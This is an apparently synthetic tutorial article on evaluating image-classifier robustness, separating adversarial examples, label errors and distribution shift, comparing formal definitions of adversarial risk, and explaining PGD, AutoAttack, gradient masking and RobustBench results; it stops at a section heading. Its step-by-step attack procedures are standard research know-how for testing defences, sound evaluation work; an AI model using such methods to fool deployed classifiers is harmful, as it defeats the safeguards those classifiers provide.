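# Adversarial examples, label noise and distribution shift: telling them apart when evaluating a classifier's robustness

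## Three ways a prediction can be counted as wrong

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "panda", "pier" or "canoe". Developers train it on a large collection of pictures that people have already labelled with a class, adjusting the program until its answers mostly match the labels. They then test it on other labelled pictures and count how often its answers differ from the labels. A classifier is robust if its answers stay right when the pictures change, whether because somebody tampered with them or because they come from somewhere new. Most measurements of robustness use the same count of disagreements, but a disagreement can have several unrelated causes.

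Suppose a test set holds a photograph under the class "panda" and a classifier returns "gibbon". The count goes up by one.

A prediction can be counted as wrong because someone deliberately altered the image's pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to a photograph from ImageNet, a large public collection. They computed whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the network's loss, the quantity that training had reduced, and then moved each number by 0.007 in the direction that increased it. On the scale that network uses, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, and people cannot see it. The network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy,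 Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already reported that hardly perceptible changes could alter a network's answer.

A correct prediction can also be counted as wrong because the dataset's label is wrong, as when a classifier answers "gibbon" for a photograph of a gibbon that is labelled as something else. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, went through 50,000 ImageNet pictures and found one labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. They identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

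The picture may also show a real panda and have the right label, but come from an unfamiliar source. For example, an automatic camera might have taken it in a forest at night, while the training pictures all came from zoos in daylight. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) separates this kind of change from deliberate manipulation. The object stays the same but its background or style differs, as when a sketch replaces a photograph.

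There is also a duller possibility. The photograph may be ordinary in every respect, and the classifier simply gets it wrong.

### What scoring compares

Let x be an input, here the array of numbers that encodes a picture, and let h be the classifier, so that h(x) is its prediction. The true label c(x) is the class the picture belongs to, in practice the class that careful human judges agree on. The recorded label y is the class stored in the dataset. If somebody alters x, the result is x′. A distribution is a source of pictures together with how probable each kind of picture is. P is the distribution that produced the training data, and Q is the one that produced the test data.

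Scoring depends only on whether h(x) ≠ y for each picture. Accuracy on n test pictures is the number with h(x) = y, divided by n. Researchers call this clean accuracy when nobody has modified the pictures. The calculation does not use the true label or each picture's history or origin.

| Explanation | What changes in the comparison | A clear case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The input: x′ takes the place of x | h(x) = y and c(x′) = c(x) = y, but h(x′) ≠ y |
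| Wrong label | The recorded label | h(x) = c(x), but y ≠ c(x) |
| Distribution shift | The source of the input: Q differs from P | y = c(x), x comes from Q, and h(x) ≠ y |
| Ordinary error | Nothing | y = c(x), x comes from P, and h(x) ≠ y |

An ordinary error and an error under shift look the same on a single picture. Shift is a property of a whole collection, so finding evidence for it requires comparing error rates over many pictures from P and many from Q. Even then, the boundary is partly a matter of judgement. Spratling (2023) points out in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* that everything outside the training set is, strictly speaking, new to the classifier, so the line between familiar and unfamiliar data is arbitrary.

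When the label y is wrong, a correct prediction, h(x) = c(x), is counted as an error, and a wrong prediction that matches y is counted as correct. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) models the recorded label as the true label passed through a corrupting function, with disagreement among people labeling medical images as one example. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) distinguish original accuracy, which uses the dataset's labels as they stand, from corrected accuracy, which uses labels that people have repaired and excludes images whose labels nobody could repair.

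*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, divides the cases differently from the table. For text classifiers, it treats attacks as a kind of distribution shift, since an attacker who turns "place" into "plcae" is in effect drawing from a new distribution close to the old one. This view is coherent, but it obscures a difference in how the inputs are chosen. A change of source, such as a move from film reviews to tweets, happens without regard to the classifier under test, whereas an attacker picks an input because that classifier gets it wrong.

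### Three datasets

Researchers usually collect one dataset, split it into a training set and a test set, and hope that this makes P and Q the same. Three image datasets account for most robustness experiments.

MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They come from two older collections, one used for training and written by employees of the US Census Bureau, the other used for testing and written by high school students. MNIST's makers mixed the two to avoid a shift between the training and test data.

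CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. The pictures come from the web, and paid students labelled them.

The version of ImageNet that nearly everyone uses has 1,000 classes taken from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) puts its size at 1,431,167 annotated pictures. The official test labels are not public, so researchers test on the 50,000 validation pictures instead. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), the makers used software to pick a likely class from the text around a picture on the web. Crowd workers then said whether the object was there, without seeing any alternative class. The makers gathered the validation pictures by the same procedure, but up to three years after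 the training pictures.

The label y is much more reliable in some of these datasets than in others. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, then asked five crowd workers about each. The workers confirmed errors in 0.15% of MNIST's test labels, 0.54% of CIFAR-10's and 5.83% of ImageNet's. The ImageNet figure is a lower bound because the workers saw only flagged pictures. Volkov and colleagues looked at every picture and put the error rate at about 12%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) excludes the pictures that Volkov and colleagues were unsure about and reports 11.1%. At that rate, a classifier that always returned a true class could score at most 88.9% against the original labels.

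Even c(x) is an idealisation here, because some validation pictures don't have exactly one correct class. According to the same relabelling, a third of them show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show none from the list.

### Distance and the perturbation budget

An attacker's change to a picture is "slight" if the distance between x and x′ is small. The two standard distances are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every number. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single number.

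If the brightness values of a four-pixel image change from (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80) to (0.23, 0.46, 0.50, 0.80), the differences are 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0. The ℓ2 distance between the two images is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.04.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance an attacker may move an input. It is part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may do. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, fixes ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. These budgets come from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that no allowed change should alter the true label, though some might.

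The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different changes to an image, so calling a classifier "robust" means little without stating the distance and ε. A CIFAR-10 image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 8/255, about 0.031, uses up the ℓ∞ budget but gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

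For a given perturbation budget ε, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which no allowed perturbation makes the prediction differ from the label used for scoring. Testers can't check every allowed perturbation of a large network's input, so they run the strongest attacks they have, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy as ε grows, since one budget gives only one point.

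### Why the cause matters

A practical reason to tell the three apart is that their remedies differ. Developers can reduce errors on adversarial examples by training on them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both adversarial and ordinary MNIST digits, and its error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the noise.

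Relabelling corrects wrong labels, which changes the score without changing the classifier. When Volkov and colleagues replaced ImageNet's labels with their own, GPT-5.4's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, partly because the new scoring accepts any listed object that is in the picture. The score of EVA-02, a network trained with ImageNet's labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%.

The usual remedy for distribution shift is broader training data. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites evidence that the diversity of the training data is the main source of robustness in CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images.

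These remedies are poor substitutes for one another. In the earlier studies that Spratling reviews, many defences against attack do nothing for pictures with blur or noise, and methods that help with blur and noise typically fail to stop attacks. However, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that improving resistance to ℓ2 attacks provably improves resistance to random noise. The guarantee does not extend to natural shifts in general, because a change of season or camera is not limited to a small distance from the original picture.

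The causes also affect what an error rate can predict. Clean accuracy on well-labelled pictures from P estimates how often the classifier will succeed on future pictures from P, but it gives almost no information about how the classifier will do under attack. The MNIST network that failed on 89.4% of attacked digits was of a type that got about 1% of ordinary digits wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains the general reason using the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately. A simple linear model shows the same difference between random and deliberate changes. If the model adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the total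 by εmn, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel.

We also can't safely infer how vulnerable a classifier is to accidents from how vulnerable it is to attacks. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) distinguishes the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, which is what an attacker wants to know, from the probability that an accidental disturbance will flip the prediction. In one of the paper's cases, a fog forecast for an airport, a very small change to the input could flip the prediction even if measurement error hardly ever produces that change.

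An error count full of wrong labels is the least useful for predicting how a classifier will perform, and it can favour the wrong classifier. Northcutt and colleagues tested two networks on ImageNet and measured their accuracy against corrected labels. They found that the small network ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 once originally mislabelled pictures make up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. Accuracy measured against the original labels would still favour ResNet-50.

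An error can also have more than one of these causes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that a shift that preserves the images' meaning can drastically change how well an adversarially trained model resists attacks. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested attack patches on driving scenes from Waymo, which had not been used to make the patches. Against one vision-language model, InternVL3-2B, the attacks succeeded 35.4% of the time on these scenes, compared with 57.7% on familiar data. But the model's failures changed from mostly missing the object to mostly putting it in the wrong place or naming something else, which a system relying on the model cannot detect.

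In ImageNet's "canoe" class, the same photograph can have a wrong label and come from a shifted distribution. Kisel and colleagues found that the training pictures are mainly of canoes, with many kayaks and other boats among them, while every validation picture shows a kayak. ImageNet has no "kayak" class, so the validation pictures are mislabelled and no available class quite fits them. They also come from a different source than the training data. When the researchers described the class to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, as "kayak" instead of "canoe", its accuracy on the class rose from 48% to 100%. An attacker could also alter one of these validation pictures within a budget of 4/255. If the classifier then returned "paddle", another ImageNet class that may well be visible in the picture, the result would be counted as a single error, even though the label was wrong, the distribution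 had shifted and the image had been attacked.

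## What counts as an adversarial example

In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is an input that somebody designed to make a classifier give a wrong output, such as the altered picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon. A tester cannot use this definition to count adversarial examples. A picture doesn't show why somebody made it, and some test sets described as "adversarial" contain unaltered photographs chosen because models misclassify them. The definition also sets no limit on the change, so an attacker could paint over the panda and count the changed output as an error. Finally, the tester needs the correct label for the altered picture to judge whether the output is wrong, and nobody has labelled that picture.

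Researchers avoid part of this problem by leaving out intent and limiting how far the input can change. They ask whether the classifier h goes wrong on some input x′ within a distance ε of an ordinary input x. But they disagree about what counts as "wrong".

### Three formal definitions

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use by what each compares with h(x′), the prediction on the altered input. As before, c gives the true label.

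| Definition | x′ counts if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The prediction is wrong for the altered input |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The prediction differs from the one on the original input |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The prediction differs from the original input's true label |

The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and the attacker tries to push x into it. The name "corrupted instance" comes from thinking of x′ as a damaged copy of x, from which the classifier should still recover x's label.

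Each definition gives a risk, the probability that a randomly drawn x has at least one qualifying x′ within the budget. Each also gives a robustness, the average distance an attacker has to move an input before it qualifies. With a budget of zero, the error-region and corrupted-instance risks both equal the ordinary error rate, and the prediction-change risk is zero.

The altered panda picture is an adversarial example under each definition. The network classified the original picture correctly, and the altered picture still shows a panda, so h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are all "panda" and the new prediction, "gibbon", differs from each of them. In general, the definitions coincide if the clean prediction is correct, h(x) = c(x), and nearby inputs share a true label, c(x′) = c(x). The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide under the second assumption alone.

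Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, say that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. This slightly overstates the agreement. The definitions can differ when a network misclassifies the clean input, and even the best defended networks for CIFAR-10 do so on about 6% of test images. They can also differ when nearby inputs have different labels, which depends on the size of the perturbation budget.

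### A worked example on a line

A one-dimensional problem shows how much the definitions can differ. Let x be a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Its true class is "positive" if x is at least 0 and "negative" otherwise. The classifier has learned a slightly wrong threshold and predicts "positive" only if x is at least 0.1. An attacker may move x by up to 0.05. The interval has length 2, so any part of it with length L has probability L/2.

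The classifier is wrong between 0 and 0.1, which gives an ordinary risk of 5%.

- **Error region.** The attacker can reach the stretch from 0 to 0.1 from anywhere between −0.05 and 0.15. That is a length of 0.2, so the risk is 10%.
- **Prediction change.** The attacker has to carry x across the classifier's threshold at 0.1, which is possible between 0.05 and 0.15. The risk is 5%.
- **Corrupted instance.** A truly positive x qualifies if the attacker can get it below 0.1, or if it is there already, so everything from 0 to 0.15 qualifies. A truly negative x would have to reach 0.1, and none is close enough. The risk is 7.5%.

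Individual points show where the differences come from.

| x | True class | Prediction | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | negative | negative | yes | no | no |
| 0.02 | positive | negative | yes | no | yes |
| 0.07 | positive | negative | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.12 | positive | positive | yes | yes | yes |

An attacker can move the input at −0.03 to 0.01, where the true class is positive. The classifier still predicts "negative", so it is now wrong. At 0.07, the classifier is already wrong. Moving that input to 0.11 makes the prediction correct, but the prediction-change definition counts this as a successful attack.

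At least one of the two assumptions fails for inputs between −0.05 and 0.1. Outside that range, the only inputs that count as adversarial lie between 0.1 and 0.15. They have a probability of 2.5% and count under every definition. So in this example, the definitions disagree only where at least one assumption fails.

If the classifier instead uses the correct threshold, 0, it never errs, so its error-region risk is zero at any budget. But any x within 0.05 of the threshold can still cross it and change the prediction, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are both 5%. Both definitions count these changes as failures even though the new predictions are correct. Partly for this reason, Diochnos and colleagues use the error region as their default definition. They also point out that one published proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict relies on the corrupted-instance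 definition.

Prediction change can also make a poor classifier look robust. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything has a prediction-change risk of zero, even though it is wrong half the time. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) object to measures based on prediction change for this reason in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*.

A stricter hybrid definition requires the prediction on x′ to differ from both c(x) and c(x′). It gives 7.5% for the flawed classifier and zero for the perfect one. Diochnos and colleagues describe a version that also subtracts the ordinary risk. This leaves 2.5% for the flawed classifier, the same figure as on the inputs where both assumptions hold.

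### When the definitions disagree by a factor of five

The example on the line is contrived, and its gaps are modest. Diochnos and colleagues looked for larger gaps in a standard problem from learning theory. The inputs are random strings of n bits, and distance is the number of bits an attacker flips. The true rule is a monotone conjunction, which outputs "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. The classifier is also a monotone conjunction, with its own list that may be longer or shorter.

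Here |h| is the length of the classifier's list and |c| is the length of the true one. They proved that the average number of flips needed under prediction change is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|). Under the corrupted-instance definition, it lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. Both numbers depend on the classifier's list and hardly at all on the true one. Under the error-region definition, if the two lists differ, the number lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1, so a short true list is enough to make it small.

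They then ran a learning algorithm, FIND-S, on strings of 100 bits. It starts with all 100 bits on its list and deletes every bit that is 0 in a training example labelled "yes". Each run used 7,232 training examples, and they averaged 500 runs for each length of the true list. When the true list has 20 or more bits, fewer than one in a million random strings satisfy it, so the training set almost never contains a "yes" and the algorithm keeps all 100 bits. The resulting classifier is still almost perfectly accurate, since "no" is nearly always right.

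The classifier's robustness was about 50 flips under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, it was about half the length of the true list, or about 10 flips for a list of 20.

This classifier answers "yes" only when all 100 bits of a string are 1, so an attacker starting from a random string must flip about 50 zeros to change its answer. The correct answer depends on only 20 of the bits, and is "yes" when all of those are 1. The attacker can therefore make the classifier wrong by flipping the roughly 10 zeros among those 20, because the correct answer becomes "yes" while the classifier still says "no". A tester who checks only whether the predictions change would think the classifier was about five times as robust as it is.

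The size of the gap depends on the learning algorithm. With a different algorithm, whose lists never grew longer than the true list, the definitions mostly gave similar numbers. When the true list had eight bits or fewer, FIND-S recovered it exactly, so robustness was infinite under the error-region definition and finite under the other two.

Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, but an imperfect one can have many. Diochnos and colleagues proved that, for any classification problem on uniformly random n-bit strings, an attacker can raise a classifier's error from 1% to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits, which is 117 bits out of 10,000. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended this kind of result to a broad family of distributions. Neither proof covers the distribution of real photographs.

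### What testers measure in practice

An attack tries many altered versions of each picture, and nobody has labelled any of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the error-region definition typically can't be measured, and use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Diochnos and colleagues would accept the corrupted-instance definition as an approximation, provided that people don't confuse it with the error-region definition.

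Benchmarks do not have the true label c(x) either, so they compare the prediction with the recorded label y. Robust accuracy is therefore one minus the corrupted-instance risk, computed with y in place of c(x).

If the classifier already misclassifies x, the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions both count x as an adversarial example at distance zero. Under these definitions, a robust accuracy of 60% could therefore belong to a classifier that gets 95% of clean images right and loses 35 points to attacks, or to one that starts at 65% and loses 5. Only clean accuracy distinguishes the two. Under the prediction-change definition, a clean error does not count until someone finds a nearby input with a different prediction.

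A wrong label can distort robust accuracy in either direction, as it does clean accuracy. A network that answers "sidewinder" for the ImageNet sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper" is marked wrong before any attack. If a network answers "Saharan horned viper" and an attack changes its answer to "sidewinder", the attack counts as a success even though the new answer is right. Attacking only the pictures for which the classifier's initial answer matches the label removes the first problem but not the second. The prediction-change definition avoids both because it uses no labels. The error-region definition avoids them only if somebody judges the altered picture afresh.

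### Searching for the worst input

All three definitions depend only on whether a suitable x′ exists. Finding one, or showing that none exists, is a separate problem. According to Croce and colleagues, computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. Testers instead search for a suitable x′, and they need a quantity to guide the search.

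That quantity is usually the loss, L, which is large when the network gives the labelled class a low score. Let f be the network, θ its adjustable parameters and δ the change to the input. The adversarial risk is the average, over inputs and labels, of the worst loss within the budget:

R(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Adversarial training aims to minimise R(θ) over θ. This is the min-max objective, in which the developer chooses θ to minimise the loss that the attacker chooses δ to maximise.

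Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual way to approximate the maximum. (In an attack it climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word.) With an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells the attacker, for every number in the picture, whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss.
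3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project back into the allowed region: reset any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to exactly ε away, and clip everything to the range of valid pixel values.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, and check whether the prediction has changed to something other than y.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500, with a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 and a step size of α = 2/255 ≈ 0.008. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 0.531 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, and the projection returns it to 0.531. If the gradient has changed sign by then because the other pixels have changed, the value can move back down. The attack on the panda took a single step, so it could not make this kind of correction.

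In adversarial training, developers run such a search on each batch of training images, then adjust θ to reduce the loss on the altered images. The search may miss the worst δ, so the loss they reduce is a lower bound on the true maximum. The robustness gained can also fail to carry over to new images. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which a network reached 97% accuracy under attack on its training images but 47% on test images.

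### AutoAttack

PGD has settings, such as the step size and the number of rounds, and a tester who picks them badly gets a weak attack. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to take these choices out of the tester's hands. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and it assumes that the attacker knows the network completely. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the current components, which run in this order:

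1. **APGD with cross-entropy loss.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. If progress stalls, the attack halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. Cross-entropy is the ordinary training loss.
2. **Targeted APGD with the difference of logits ratio.** A logit is the raw score that a network gives a class. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it can shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy loss until a computer rounds it to zero. This attack instead uses the gap between the scores of the labelled class and a chosen rival, divided by the spread among the scores, so rescaling has no effect.
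3. **Targeted FAB.** The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that turns the prediction into a chosen rival class. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
4. **Square Attack.** This one uses no gradients. It alters randomly placed squares of the picture, looks at the network's output and keeps the alterations that help.

Each attack runs only on the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the previous attacks. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean pictures correctly. If the first attack causes errors on 30 of them, the second runs on the remaining 60. If the second causes 4 more errors and the last two cause none, the reported robust accuracy is 56%.

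That 56% is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it but not raise it. A successful attack finds an actual x′ on which the classifier fails, but if all four attacks fail, there may still be such an x′ that they did not find.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction on a given picture. One simple method starts with the range of values allowed for each pixel, carries these ranges through the network layer by layer, and works out a range of possible scores for each class. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the method fails to certify many pictures that are safe. The share of pictures that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust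 accuracy.

For one small network on the public leaderboard RobustBench, the two bounds are close: its developers can prove 32.24% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. That leaves only about 40 of the 10,000 test pictures undecided, but it comes with a clean accuracy of just 44.73%. Croce and colleagues say that certificates often badly underestimate the robustness of networks that were not trained for them, so RobustBench ranks networks by attack alone. A certificate also covers only the network's predictions, and cannot establish that the label was right or that it stays right throughout the budget.

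### How weak attacks made defences look strong

A defence can stop a gradient attack without moving the nearest misclassified input farther away. If a network first rounds its input to a few coarse levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to choose a step, and the network seems almost as accurate under attack as without it. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many early defences were found to depend on gradient masking when Athalye and colleagues circumvented them with stronger attacks in 2018.

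Croce and colleagues tested one such defence with increasingly strong attacks. It replaces the network's usual activation function with one that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's output jump as the input changes. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. More than ten points of that drop came from Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, after the gradient attacks had finished. This is suspicious, because an attacker who can use gradients should do better than one who cannot. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack from 30 random points instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

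Four other published defences on the leaderboard have clean accuracies from 89% to 94%, but their accuracies under AutoAttack are between 0% and 1.35%. An undefended network has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues test the attack itself by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. For each clean picture, they sample some points close to it and some on the edge of the budget. They leave the body of the network unchanged and replace its final layer with one trained to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every sampled point on the edge is an adversarial example by construction. They then run the original attack on the modified network, along with a purely random search to see how hard the task is.

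Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. A failure means that the evaluation gives no reason to believe the defence works, though it still might. A pass is only limited evidence that the evaluation is sound, because the planted example could be easier to find than a real one.

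Several checks that take less work are now routine. The checklist by Carlini and colleagues calls for using a diverse set of attacks, checking that each has run long enough to converge, and including adaptive attacks designed against the particular defence. An attack allowed perturbations of any size should always succeed, and if it does not, something is broken. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level left by the gradient attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) applies the same reasoning in reverse. On its CIFAR-10 networks, FAB and Square Attack found nothing that APGD had missed, as one would expect if the gradients are reliable.

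AutoAttack is still not safe to use on its own. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add dummy classes to a network's list of possible answers. A standard attack pushes the prediction towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and the defence makes sure this is a harmless dummy class. The attack stops there, so the measured robustness is far too high.

### RobustBench in 2026

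Croce and colleagues restrict RobustBench to networks whose robustness AutoAttack is reasonably likely to measure accurately. They exclude networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. If an outside attack does better than AutoAttack, they publish its result and use this "best known" figure in the ranking.

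In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it in 2024 with 300 million additional synthetic images. The network that made PGD training popular in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.66%, with a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

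Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 defended networks in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, none newer than 2024. Bunzel compared 96 of them with undefended networks of the same or a closely related design, and the defended networks' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average.

Bunzel names a different network as the most robust, because that comparison goes by AutoAttack alone. The network in question is Bartoldson's with an operator called MeanSparse added, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. AutoAttack gives it 75.28%. But the operator obstructs gradients, and when attackers replaced it with a smooth stand-in while computing them, the figure fell to 73.10%. The leaderboard has several cases of this kind, where somebody added a component to a finished network:

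| Dataset | Component and base network | Base network, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

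In every row, the network looks more robust than before under AutoAttack but is slightly less robust under the best known attack. The comparison may be a bit unfair, since not all of the base networks have been tested with an attack tailored to them. Still, the attack on the neural ODE block took little ingenuity. It included adversarial examples made against the base network, which also worked on the new one.

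For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack seems to be close to the best current attacks, at least in ℓ∞. *Adversarial Frontiers* compares it with a pool of other attacks over a range of budgets, on a scale where 100% means matching the pool's best result on every picture. On 13 networks not used to tune the competing attacks, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% in ℓ∞. In ℓ2, its lowest score was 93.7%. The pool's best result is only an upper bound on robustness, so the distance to the true worst case is unknown.

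The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget ε. When *Adversarial Frontiers* varied ε in ℓ2, 17 of its 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Small shortcuts in evaluation also matter when the leading entries are a point or two apart. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from a quarter of the test images and without FAB, and its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's for the same networks.

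## Perturbations that change the correct answer

Benchmarks such as RobustBench score every attacked picture against the label of the original. This is fair only if no allowed change can alter what the picture shows. But an attacker who may adjust every pixel of a small picture can sometimes turn a horse into something people call a dog. The label "horse" is then wrong for the altered picture, so the attack has created label noise. If the network answers "dog", the benchmark counts a correct answer as an error.

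An invalid adversarial example is an attacked input that no longer shows its original class. It may show a different class or nothing recognisable. Together with the network's answer, this gives six possible outcomes for a picture that the network classified correctly before the attack:

| | x′ still shows the original class | x′ shows another class | x′ shows no class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | Correct, counted as correct | Wrong, counted as correct | No right answer exists, counted as correct |
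| The answer changes | Wrong, counted as an error | Possibly right, counted as an error | No right answer exists, counted as an error |

The usual score is reliable only while the original class survives. Once the class has changed, a network gains credit for failing to notice.

### Too sensitive or not sensitive enough

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) names two of these outcomes. In both, the classifier h is right about the original input x, and the altered input x′ is within distance ε of x.

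- **Sensitivity-based adversarial example.** The prediction changes, h(x′) ≠ h(x). The definition assumes that the true label stays the same, but nobody checks this.
- **Invariance-based adversarial example.** The prediction stays the same, h(x′) = h(x), but the true label changes to another class, c(x′) ≠ c(x).

The altered panda is a sensitivity-based adversarial example. In the problem on a line, the input that an attacker moved from −0.03 to 0.01 is an invariance-based one, because its true class changed but the prediction did not.

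The limit on distance matters for invariance-based examples too. Without it, an attacker could start from a handwritten 8 and replace it with a real image of a different digit that the classifier misreads as an 8.

A classifier can have both weaknesses while making almost no errors on ordinary data. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with two concentric spheres, of radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The task is to identify which sphere a point lies on. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and still classifies nearly all random points correctly.

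An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase the coordinates that the classifier ignores until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier's output is still "inner", so this is an invariance-based example. An attacker can also start from a point on the outer sphere, shrink the coordinates that the classifier uses, and enlarge the ignored ones to keep the point on that sphere. The output changes to "inner" although the correct answer is still "outer", so this is a sensitivity-based example. Sensitivity attacks fail on the inner sphere and invariance attacks fail on the outer one, so a tester who tries only one kind of attack will miss the errors that the other kind finds.

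### Why one distance leads to a trade-off

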